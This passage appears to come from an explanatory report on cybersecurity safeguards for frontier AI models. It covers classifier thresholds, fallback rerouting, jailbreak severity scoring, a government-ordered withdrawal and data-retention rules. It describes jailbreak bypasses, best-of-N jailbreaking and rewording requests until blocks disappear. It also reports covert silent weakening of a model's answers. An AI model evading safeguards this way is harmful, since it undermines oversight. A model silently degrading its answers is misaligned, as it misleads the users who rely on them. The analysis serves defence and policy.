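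In a simplified example with invented error rates, a probe with a threshold of 0.8 misses 20% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of security questions and 0.2% of ordinary requests. With Google's weights, the total is (5 × 20) + (2 × 5) + (50 × 0.2) = 120. At a threshold of 0.6, the probe misses only 10% of attacks but wrongly flags 10% of security questions and 1.5% of ordinary requests, for a total of 50 + 20 + 75 = 145. The higher threshold is better here because its weighted total is lower.

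If missed attacks counted as 10 instead of 5, the totals would be 220 and 195, and the lower threshold would be the better choice. The best threshold for the same probe therefore depends on how seriously the provider takes a missed attack compared with a blocked customer.

Google also gives little weight to wrongly blocking a defender's request. A wrongly flagged security question counts only 1/25 as much as a wrongly flagged ordinary one. That is reasonable for a general product like Gemini, but the hospital's analyst would object, since most of her requests are security questions.

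Anthropic widened Fable 5's safety margin as a precaution. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company expected this to frustrate users but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because one that gets just past the threshold will often reach only requests that were probably harmless anyway.

### Prohibited and high-risk dual-use requests

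A threshold sets how sure a classifier has to be, but the provider also has to define what the classifier looks for. Anthropic defines four categories of use and aims to block two of them entirely on Fable 5. These are prohibited use, which mainly helps attackers, and high-risk dual use, which is also normal professional work.

Prohibited requests include:

- writing or improving malware, including ransomware and spyware;
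- building the servers that attackers use to control infected machines;
- sabotaging power, water, transport or medical equipment;
- hiding an attack from antivirus software or deleting the evidence;
- attacking the systems that direct internet traffic.

High-risk dual-use requests include those for help with penetration testing, exploit development, breaking into accounts, and moving from one compromised machine to others on the network. They also include security assessments of industrial controls, telephone networks and payment systems.

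Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as evading antivirus software during a test. It prohibits them anyway because they can do a lot of harm and are common in real attacks.

The distinction between dual-use and prohibited requests matters most when a customer asks for fewer blocks. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an Anthropic help page from before the three-tier programme, explains that Anthropic blocked both kinds by default but could lift the dual-use blocks for verified customers. The analyst could therefore have applied for permission to write an exploit for the hospital's file-transfer server, but verification would not have let her write working ransomware to test the hospital's backups.

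Anthropic forbids any request with "stated malicious intent", in addition to the activities it bans in every current tier. This rule is easy to enforce when criminals carelessly reveal their plans, but they can evade it by not mentioning them.

Finding flaws is the hardest activity to classify, because defenders need it so much. Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not easily find, and it treats easier ones as low-risk. This is a sensible way to limit what attackers gain, but it is hard to apply to a request such as "check this file for flaws", which could turn up a beginner's mistake or something only a top expert would notice. A classifier that also checks the model's answer is more likely to tell these apart. As competitors release more capable models, the rule may also allow Fable to find flaws that it is now blocked from finding.

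The classifiers don't always apply these categories as Anthropic intends. Anthropic lists taking malware apart to see how it works as benign on Fable 5, but it says in an October 2026 help page that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on generally available models. Anthropic also warns approved customers that they may still run into blocks on work their tier allows.

### Finding and fixing failures after release

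Fable 5's safeguards needed repair within days of the model's release on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers had bypassed them and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government issued its June export-control order after learning of their report.

Anthropic responded by testing how much the bypass would help an attacker. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

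Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it said blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and is little guide to how the classifier would perform against a new one. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

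Providers can also loosen a classifier after release. Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests than it did at launch, and the company could make the same kind of change for cybersecurity.

Anthropic pays or invites outsiders to look for failures so that it can find them earlier. It has run programmes with HackerOne, a company that manages rewards for reporting flaws. One offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks against unreleased safeguards. Another tested an updated version of Constitutional Classifiers before its public use. With Fable 5, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in a model already on sale, and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels 24 hours a day.

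Reporting programmes produce disagreements about what counts as a serious failure. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale as a common measure for such disputes and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

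An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks does it work for?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker learn the technique?

The assessor adds the four scores to get a starting level. Anthropic can raise the level, for example if there is no quick fix, but cannot lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

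Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero makes the whole jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. Today every scanner can detect the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass gave attackers nothing that other models would not, so its capability gain would also be at or near zero.

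This is a sensible way to measure how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, but if several models share the same failure, each company can point to the others and score its own as minor, even though attackers benefit from all of them. The scale also leaves room for judgement about which other tools count as available, and much can depend on that judgement. In the Amazon case, Anthropic saw a minor bypass, while the government had seen enough to restrict the model.

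## Blocking, rerouting, suspending and withdrawing access

After a classifier flags a request, the provider has to decide how strongly to respond. Responses range from warning the user to withdrawing the model from every customer, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A mistaken warning would delay the hospital's analyst by a few seconds, but a mistaken suspension could delay her test by a week. The provider therefore needs better evidence for harsher measures, unless an attack is already under way and waiting would be worse.

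### From a warning to a withdrawal

The table lists the main measures in rough order of severity. OpenAI's April plan called for proportionate, evidence-based responses but did not set a threshold for each. The entries on evidence therefore mostly reflect how much harm a mistake would do.

| Measure | How fast it acts | Evidence needed | Who else it affects | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
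| **Warning** | Seconds, if automated | One flag | Usually nobody | The user can carry on |
| **Refusal** | Seconds, sometimes partway through an answer | One score above the threshold | Anyone waiting for the work | The user can revise the request or use another tool |
| **Fallback** | Seconds | One score above the threshold | Anyone relying on the weaker answer | The user can switch back, but may trigger it again |
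| **Extra authentication** | At the next request or login | Signs of a stolen account, or risky use by an unverified one | People and software sharing the login | The user proves their identity |
| **Lower quota** | As soon as the provider changes the limit | A pattern of heavy or suspicious use | Everyone sharing the quota | The provider restores the limit |
| **Lower access tier** | As soon as the provider changes the permission | Misuse, or failure to meet the tier's conditions | The whole team, if it shares the tier | The provider reviews the customer again |
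| **Account suspension** | Immediately after an automated or human decision | Repeated flags, or strong evidence of serious misuse | Possibly a whole organisation | The suspension expires or an appeal succeeds |
| **Withdrawal of a model** | Hours | A danger that narrower measures cannot contain, or a legal order | Every customer | The provider restores the model, but customers have lost working time |

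Extra authentication helps when a thief has taken over an analyst's account, but a criminal using his own account may pass the check. A lower quota would slow someone attacking thousands of servers. It would rarely stop a request for a single exploit, because one request fits within almost any quota.

OpenAI can also delay an answer on some GPT-5.6 models while an automated system runs another check, according to its help page. If an account has recently sent many risky-looking requests, the checks can temporarily apply to everything it sends to those models. After a morning of questions about exploits, the analyst might wait longer for help with an ordinary email. She could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model that does not use these checks. OpenAI says a notice about the checks does not by itself mean that it has found a violation.

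A suspension can also affect people who did nothing suspicious. Suppose a software company offers an assistant to 50 hospitals through one OpenAI account, and a criminal gets access at one of them. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that OpenAI may temporarily cut off the software company's whole organisation if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. The company can reduce this risk by including a unique code for each user, called a safety identifier, in its requests. OpenAI can then suspend only that user, after human review and warnings. The page refers to a seven-day period for these limits, and customers who need access sooner can appeal to support.

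These rules apply to API models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through the response. One likely reason is that OpenAI has less stored traffic from these customers to examine later.

### How fallback works on Fable 5

Anthropic chose fallback to another model as the main response to flagged requests when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), requests that the classifiers flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train another model) went to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic considered an answer from Opus 4.8 far better for the user than an outright refusal.

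Fallback also makes it easier for a provider to use a low threshold, because a false positive does less harm if the user still gets a useful answer.

Suppose the analyst asks Fable to explain the file-transfer server's settings and then to write an exploit. In Anthropic's apps, fallback now works as follows, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*:

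1. The classifier flags the second request, and Fable does not complete an answer.
2. The app sends the same request to Opus 4.8, displays a notice and labels the answer with that model's name.
3. Opus handles the rest of the conversation unless the analyst switches back to Fable.

If she switches back, her original request may trigger another fallback because it is still part of the conversation. The classifiers also check everything else the model reads, including files and search results, so a malware report in her project folder could trigger a fallback even if her own question is harmless. She can turn off automatic switching so that the conversation pauses instead, and then edit the request or choose another model.

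The fallback model, Opus 4.8, has its own safeguards and may also refuse to write the exploit.

Customers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the standard HTTP success code, 200, along with a reason for stopping. Software that checks only the code could record a blocked security scan as finished.

Anthropic reported that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. That early figure is an average across all users and subjects, and most users do not do security work, so the rate for security sessions could be much higher. As a hypothetical example, if 2% of sessions involved security and 80% of those triggered a fallback, security work would cause fallbacks in only 1.6% of all sessions. On its help page, Anthropic tells people doing routine security tasks to expect high fallback rates.

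Some independent testers had trouble evaluating Fable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports a fallback rate of 100% on the ProgramBench test, so a score from that test would reveal little about Fable itself.

Fallback to a weaker model denies an attacker only the help that the weaker model can't or won't give. In the Amazon case, Opus 4.8 found the same flaws as Fable. This is consistent with Anthropic's aim of withholding Fable's exceptional abilities, but a provider has to reconsider which model to substitute as models improve. Anthropic now sends Fable's flagged biology requests to Opus 5 but still sends offensive security requests to Opus 4.8.

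On Opus 5 and 5.5, requests for exploits or penetration testing may fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract either model's internal reasoning instead of rerouting them, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) describes Anthropic's safeguards as a control that companies depend on but don't operate. Anthropic decides which subjects the safeguards cover and how sensitive the safeguards are, so a customer such as a hospital still needs its own limits on what its staff and software can do.

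### OpenAI's rerouting in February 2026

OpenAI had used a similar method four months earlier with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported on 5 February that the model was the first OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate attacks, but it added stronger safeguards as a precaution, including sending high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

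The main difference from Fable was that OpenAI initially applied many of its checks to whole accounts. The analyst might therefore have lost the newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex, even for ordinary coding after asking a few questions about exploits. OpenAI said affected users could regain access by joining Trusted Access for Cyber. It planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, partly because Trusted Access might not suit everyone.

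At first, OpenAI notified users of rerouting only in an early test version of Codex's command-line tool, and it promised to add the notice to its other software within days. For a time, some users could therefore have received answers from GPT-5.2 without seeing a notice on screen, although the API's logs showed which model had answered.

OpenAI expected this to affect only a "very small portion" of traffic but gave no figure, so its rate cannot be compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI later said in its GPT-5.6 guidance that Codex would not silently change models when it offered a faster one.

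### Hidden limits on Fable 5's answers

Anthropic deliberately hid one of Fable 5's safeguards from users. It disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page document about its testing and safeguards. If a request concerned developing the most advanced language models, such as how to build the systems used to train them, Fable would give a weaker answer with no notice to the user.

According to the original wording, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic could limit the model's capabilities by changing the user's prompt before the model read it, by using steering vectors, which alter the model's internal numbers as it works, or by adding a small set of trained parameters. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

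Some accounts confused these limits with Anthropic's measures against copying. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* described the affected users as people suspected of trying to replicate Anthropic's technology, and WinBuzzer (2026) referred to suspected distillation. But the hidden limits covered people asking for help to develop advanced language models, even if they were not copying Claude. The original system card excluded distillation, cybersecurity and biology requests, which already triggered a visible fallback.

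Researchers objected within hours of the release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while weakening it for others, which would increase the imbalance of power. His objection would also apply to a visible block, because Anthropic had a commercial interest in limiting its competitors.

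Anthropic apologised, saying that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. On 11 June, it revised its *System Card* (2026) to describe the new safeguard. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Providers have a reasonable security argument for hiding an intervention from an attacker. An attacker who sees a block knows that the system has detected his request, so he can keep rewording it until the notice disappears. Anthropic's own help page says that editing a message before retrying often helps, and this advice could also be useful to a criminal. Forrester predicted that security teams would soon share prompts for getting around Fable's fallback. If the model silently gave worse answers instead, an attacker might waste days on an exploit that could never work, without realising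 that he should try another model.

Anthropic gave a related reason for its hidden limits, saying it wanted to avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. Those terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

The same response could seriously mislead a legitimate user. If a provider silently weakened the exploit that the hospital's analyst requested, the exploit would fail and she might wrongly conclude that the server was safe. The hospital could then delay an urgent repair. After a refusal or a visible fallback, she would at least know to use another tool or ask a colleague.

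A hidden limit also makes mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests so that it can improve its classifiers, but users can't report an intervention they don't know about. Users whose answers are unaffected also have reason to doubt them, since they can't tell whether a poor answer is an ordinary error or the result of a hidden limit.

A capable attacker could sometimes discover a hidden limit on a model's answers by running the exploit on a test machine or comparing answers from two accounts. Hiding the limit works best when answers are hard to check, which is also when an honest user is most likely to rely on a bad one. A hidden limit is therefore a poor response to a single classifier flag in security work, where false positives are common. It is easier to justify if investigators have already linked the account to a known attacker, because the provider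 is then much less likely to mislead a defender.

Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. This makes repeated attempts more expensive while keeping the blocks visible. The charge applies to requests flagged for biology, distillation and advanced AI development, where Anthropic says its false-positive rates are lowest. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, so an analyst does not pay for one blocked by mistake.

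### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A day after Anthropic revised the system card, the US government's export-control order led it to withdraw Fable altogether. The main events, all in 2026, were:

- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners.
- **12 June:** Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and disabled both models for all customers that night.
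- **26 June:** The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own products and promised to restore it on cloud platforms as soon as possible.

The order covered only foreign nationals but took effect immediately. Anthropic said it cut off everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, so the hospital could have moved its work to one of them. Any software that depended on Fable would have needed a substitute.

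Anthropic has said the order exists, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

The government cited national security and said it feared that hostile actors could bypass the models' safeguards, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases, because no provider could prevent all jailbreaks.

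Other explanations for the order are less certain:

- **A foreign threat.** The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* relayed a claim that officials feared a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the bypass. The claim came from anonymous sources.
- **Earlier unauthorised access.** Homeland Security Newswire wrote that reports of outsiders using restricted models had also influenced the White House.
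- **Punishment.** Some observers thought the government was retaliating against Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's contract terms, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The dispute was real, but it does not establish why the government issued this order. Ball said that he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security.

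The reasons for lifting the controls are also only partly public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. The Next Web noted that some outlets also credited industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, but it treated this as analysis rather than an official explanation.

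### What a narrower response would need

To comply without a worldwide shutdown, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of each person using the models. An email address or payment card does not establish nationality. An internet address gives at best a rough location, which would not identify the foreign nationals living in the US whom the order also covered.

Geoffrey Mattson, chief executive of the identity-security company SecureAuth, expects AI providers to adopt "know your customer" checks like those at banks. In *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026), he says login information is "hardly rigorous" proof of who is using a model. Mattson has a commercial interest in such checks because his company sells identity products, but Anthropic's shutdown supports his claim about logins.

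Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Collecting and checking passports for all of them would take time, exclude people without suitable documents and create a valuable target for thieves. A provider could limit the burden by checking only customers who want its most dangerous capabilities, but that would not have satisfied the June order, which covered all use of Fable by foreign nationals, including harmless work.

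The provider also needs to connect each request to the right person. If the hospital uses Fable through another company's software, Anthropic may know only the software company's account. A user identifier would help it tell users apart, but someone would still have to verify who each user was. Automated agents make this harder because one agent can start others, which can start more. Mattson said there were few standardised ways to detect who was responsible for an agent's request.

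A provider may be able to block a particular bypass technique without removing anyone's access. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the Amazon bypass while the models were offline. Until the classifier was ready, Anthropic could in principle have sent a wider range of security requests to Opus 4.8. But neither measure would have satisfied the government's order, which restricted who could use the models rather than what they could ask for. To rely on these measures instead, Anthropic would have needed a differently worded order, or enough time to negotiate one.

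Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. In its agreement with the government, it promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks. By testing models earlier, officials could find a problem while there is still time for a narrower fix than blocking the model.

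The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Limiting a release delays access for other defenders, but it disrupts less work than withdrawing access later, when more customers depend on the model.

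## What is recorded, for how long and who may read it

Before a provider suspends a hospital's account, it needs to check its records of the account's activity. Some of these records contain the customer's secrets, while others show only that an event occurred.

### Five kinds of record

The table shows what a provider might hold after the hospital's analyst has tested the file-transfer server.

| Record | What it contains | What an investigator can reconstruct | What remains unclear |
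|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts and responses** | Her questions, the server's settings, the exploit the model wrote | What she asked for and how much help she got | Whether the hospital authorised the test |
| **Tool actions** | Commands the model issued and the results it received | Which server the model probed, in what order, and what worked | Anything she did without the assistant |
| **Account data** | Name, employer, payment details, login and internet addresses | Who is responsible for the account, and which other accounts may be linked | Whether a thief was using her login |
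| **Usage counts** | Times, models used and amount of text | Working hours, sudden bursts, signs of automation | What the requests were about |
| **Safety scores** | A classifier's rating of each request | How often her requests looked risky | Whether the classifier was right |

If a command runs on the analyst's laptop, the provider's record includes only what the assistant sends back. If the model runs code on Anthropic's servers, the company can keep that session's data for up to 30 days, according to its *API and data retention*.

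A provider can also do some monitoring without keeping customers' text. In early June 2026, AWS stored no prompts or answers on Bedrock, but it could share classifier metrics with a model's developer. The developer might have learned from these that certain kinds of abuse kept recurring, but it could not have read the requests to find out whether a criminal or a penetration tester had sent them.

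### Storage, duration, access and training

Customers often treat four questions as one: whether the provider stores their data, for how long, who can read it, and whether the provider trains models on it. A provider that promises not to train on the data has answered only the last question. Training could lead a future model to repeat a customer's code to a stranger, but even if the provider never trains on the code, an employee, a thief or a court could read the stored copy.

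If a hospital uses Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's own API on the default terms, Anthropic stores its prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Automated systems check them, and a small group of staff can read them in some circumstances. Anthropic does not train on them without the hospital's permission.

The rules may differ for a freelance researcher, because individuals can use Defense Access on a consumer plan such as Pro or Max. Users on those plans choose whether to allow training on their data, according to *Claude privacy*, a blog post by the privacy company Anonyome. Anthropic can keep the data for up to five years if the user agrees, and normally for 30 days if not.

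### Ordinary retention and ZDR

AI companies commonly keep API traffic for about 30 days to look for abuse. In June, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gave a 30-day limit for ordinary API prompts and answers. Anthropic's developer documentation from November instead says the company keeps no conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. A customer who needs to know which applies should get the period written into its contract.

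Other records can last much longer:

| Record held by Anthropic | How long |
|---|---|
| Jobs submitted in batches | 29 days |
| Files uploaded through the Files API | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Prompts and answers flagged as policy violations | Up to 2 years |
| Feedback and the data attached to it | 5 years |
| Claude Code transcripts available through the Compliance API | 6 years, unless the organisation sets another period |
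| Safety scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |

A safety score can therefore outlast the text it describes by five years. An investigator looking back after four years might see that a classifier had flagged the analyst but be unable to check whether she had done anything wrong. If the analyst uses the feedback button to complain about a wrongful block, Anthropic also keeps the data associated with her complaint for five years.

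Customers have to request zero data retention (ZDR) from Anthropic, and it doesn't cover every feature. If the analyst uploads the server's configuration through the Files API, Anthropic stores the file even under ZDR, without blocking the request or returning an error.

Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep data if the law requires it or if its automated safety systems flag it. It can keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years. Security teams' ordinary work often triggers flags, so Anthropic is most likely to keep the text that the hospital most wants deleted.

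### The 30-day rule for Mythos-class models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) as a standard option for its most capable models, which it now calls Covered Models. By November, these included versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The rule applies on Anthropic's own services and on cloud platforms, and Forrester noted that it overrode customers' existing ZDR agreements.

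The change affected only organisations with ZDR, because Anthropic already stored other customers' prompts and answers. Organisations with ZDR could keep it for older models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a customer can turn on storage for a single workspace and leave the others unchanged. The hospital could use Fable in one workspace and send its most sensitive work to an older model in another.

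Anthropic says it does this because some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. Forrester reported two further purposes, finding new jailbreaks and reducing false positives.

Anthropic has changed its description of who can read the stored text. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a forum post by lebovic, preserves the original wording, which allowed employees to read conversations only if a flag indicated potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. Reviewers had to use tools that prevented them from copying, exporting or downloading anything.

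By July, Anthropic had replaced this with a more general promise. Staff could not read conversations by default, and human review could happen only through "a controlled access path". Anthropic gave a flag for potential harm as an example of a reason for review, which leaves room for other reasons. The new text also omitted the word "serious" and the ban on copying. Anthropic now promises customers less, though it may not have changed how it reviews data.

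Both versions limit access to a small set of approved reviewers and record every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The log discourages snooping and helps investigators afterwards, but it does not stop an approved reviewer from misusing what they have read. Eligible organisations can also get their own access logs and control the encryption keys.

Anthropic deletes the data automatically after the retention period, with exceptions for legal duties and safety. The June text applied the safety exception to data that was part of a safety investigation, while the later version applies it to anything the automated systems have flagged. The later version could cover many more conversations, since a classifier can flag a request that no investigator looks at. A separate Anthropic page, *Covered Models*, still refers to investigations and calls 30 days a minimum.

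Some customers objected immediately. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the data retention rule, Reuters reported on 10 June, citing The Verge. One concern was that if a flag led to an investigation, a rival could see Microsoft's confidential data, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

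For a time, Bedrock customers also had to share their data with Anthropic. InfoQ pointed out that the earlier guarantee against such sharing had helped Bedrock pass customers' procurement and legal reviews. AWS now carries out any human review itself.

### Exemptions and the rule for verified customers

Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement in September after businesses objected, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention (ZDR) until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) becomes available to them. EFS keeps monitoring records in cloud storage that the customer controls.

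The exemption is temporary and generally covers a company's own internal applications. Anthropic or the cloud platform contacts eligible organisations, and others can ask to be considered. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on exempt traffic and can withdraw the exemption, for example in response to misuse.

According to Anthropic, CVP's retention requirement applies by default even to customers using Opus and Sonnet models that would otherwise be available with ZDR. A hospital that joins CVP to get fewer blocks on Opus 5.5 therefore has to give up some confidentiality.

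An organisation that is already exempt for Fable or Mythos can use every CVP model with ZDR for internal work. It may then have looser blocks and fewer stored records, which makes its accounts attractive to thieves. Anthropic is relying on its choice of exempt customers, its remaining classifiers and the text it keeps after a flag.

### What a stolen log could reveal

A security team's prompts can contain:

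- **Unpatched flaws.** A working exploit for the hospital's server would be useful to a criminal until the hospital repaired it.
- **Credentials.** Configuration files often include passwords and keys, which the assistant may send along with the rest of the file.
- **Client code.** A testing firm may hold source code that belongs to a client who never agreed to share it with an AI company.
- **Evidence from live incidents.** If an intruder is still in the network, the defenders' prompts reveal what they have noticed and what they plan to do next.

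A single log could hold this material for thousands of organisations, so an attacker might prefer to break into the provider rather than into each customer separately.

Deletion limits how much a thief can take. If the analyst sends 100 requests each working day, a 30-day log would contain about 2,100 of them, and a one-year log about 25,000. But the most recent month is the most useful to an attacker, because the hospital may not yet have repaired the flaws or changed the passwords. Source code and patient records can stay sensitive for years.

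Encryption protects the text from someone who steals the disks, but less so from someone who takes over a reviewer's account or the monitoring system, because both need access to the unencrypted text. The hospital can reduce the damage by removing passwords and patient details before the assistant sends a file, but it would struggle to ask about a security flaw without describing it.

### Courts, contracts and data-protection law

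A provider cannot refuse a valid court order for the data it stores. In the US, section 2703 of the Stored Communications Act (title 18 of the US Code) lets the government demand stored content from companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, which appears to include providers of hosted models. Under section 2703(f), the government can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and renew the request once, while it seeks a court order. Section 2705(b) lets a court forbid the provider to tell the customer. Section 2713 requires providers to hand over data even if it is stored abroad, so a European hospital would not avoid disclosure by choosing a European data centre.

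Private lawsuits can also stop providers from deleting logs. On 13 May 2025, in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with ZDR because it had no logs of theirs to preserve. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. A court can therefore suspend the normal 30-day limit, but ZDR leaves much less data for anyone to demand.

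Forrester also worried about government access. It noted that the 30-day period matched one in a White House framework for sharing new models with the government, and said that "potential government visibility" was now close to safety monitoring. The match is weak evidence, because the framework covers models, not customers' prompts. Anthropic's reported promise to tell the government about malicious activity is a more direct reason for concern, at least for customers whom a classifier wrongly flags.

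A provider's logs can also put a customer in breach of its own contracts. A penetration tester may have agreed not to share a client's code with third parties, or to delete it within a week, and a 30-day log could breach those terms even if nobody read it. This can happen without the tester's knowledge if a software supplier switches to a Mythos-class model. Forrester advises customers to make suppliers disclose which models they use, and to set terms for logging and retention in their contracts.

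Data-protection law applies when prompts include information about people. Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. Article 28 requires a processor, a company that handles data on a customer's behalf, to follow the customer's documented instructions. Anthropic describes itself as a processor on its API. If it decides to keep the data for its own purposes, Article 28(10) could make it a controller for that use, and it would need its own legal basis. Whether it needs to keep the data for 30 days would then be a legal question as well as a technical one.

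US health law lets a supplier hold a hospital's patient information, without having to delete it immediately, if the supplier gives satisfactory assurances that it will protect the information, normally in a written contract (45 CFR 164.502(e)). Anthropic offers such a contract for eligible API features and tells customers that they don't also need zero data retention (ZDR). Its standard arrangement excludes Claude Code, so an analyst whose test turned up patient records would need to keep them out of that tool.

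### The argument over retention

Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could seriously hurt its business, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A company has little reason to annoy its largest customers without some benefit, so this is modest evidence that Anthropic believes its own argument. The security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe also endorsed the rule, but their statements appeared on Anthropic's page and included no evidence about detection.

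OpenAI agrees that some risks appear only across several interactions. In August, it argued that it could detect them with Private Safety Processing (PSP), which runs automated checks without showing the content to OpenAI staff. If OpenAI is right, a provider needs to analyse past text to detect these risks, but its staff don't need to be able to read it.

Anthropic's September exemption, which let some customers use Fable without stored text, also complicates its case that stored text is essential. Either Anthropic accepted a serious gap for those customers, or stored text is essential only for customers it knows less well, a distinction it could have made in June.

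To justify the rule, Anthropic would need to show why it needs to keep text for 30 days and how many serious attacks it caught using stored text after its real-time classifiers and safety scores had missed them. If it found nearly all of those attacks within a week of the first request, a seven-day limit would cut the amount of stored text by about three-quarters and miss few attacks. Figures on how often staff read conversations, and how many of those turned out to be innocent, would help customers judge how much the rule intrudes on their privacy.

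A customer who refuses retention would need to show that the stored text creates a risk it cannot reasonably avoid by, for example, removing passwords or keeping sensitive work in a separate workspace. A contract that forbids any outside copy of a client's code would be strong evidence. A general preference for privacy would be weaker, especially if the customer already stores the same code with the same cloud provider. The customer would also need to offer another way to detect a thief using its account, because the provider's records may be the only ones the thief cannot delete.

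## Finding misuse across sessions, accounts and long tasks

Some attacks can be recognised only from several requests together. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they cover breaking in, keeping control and avoiding detection.

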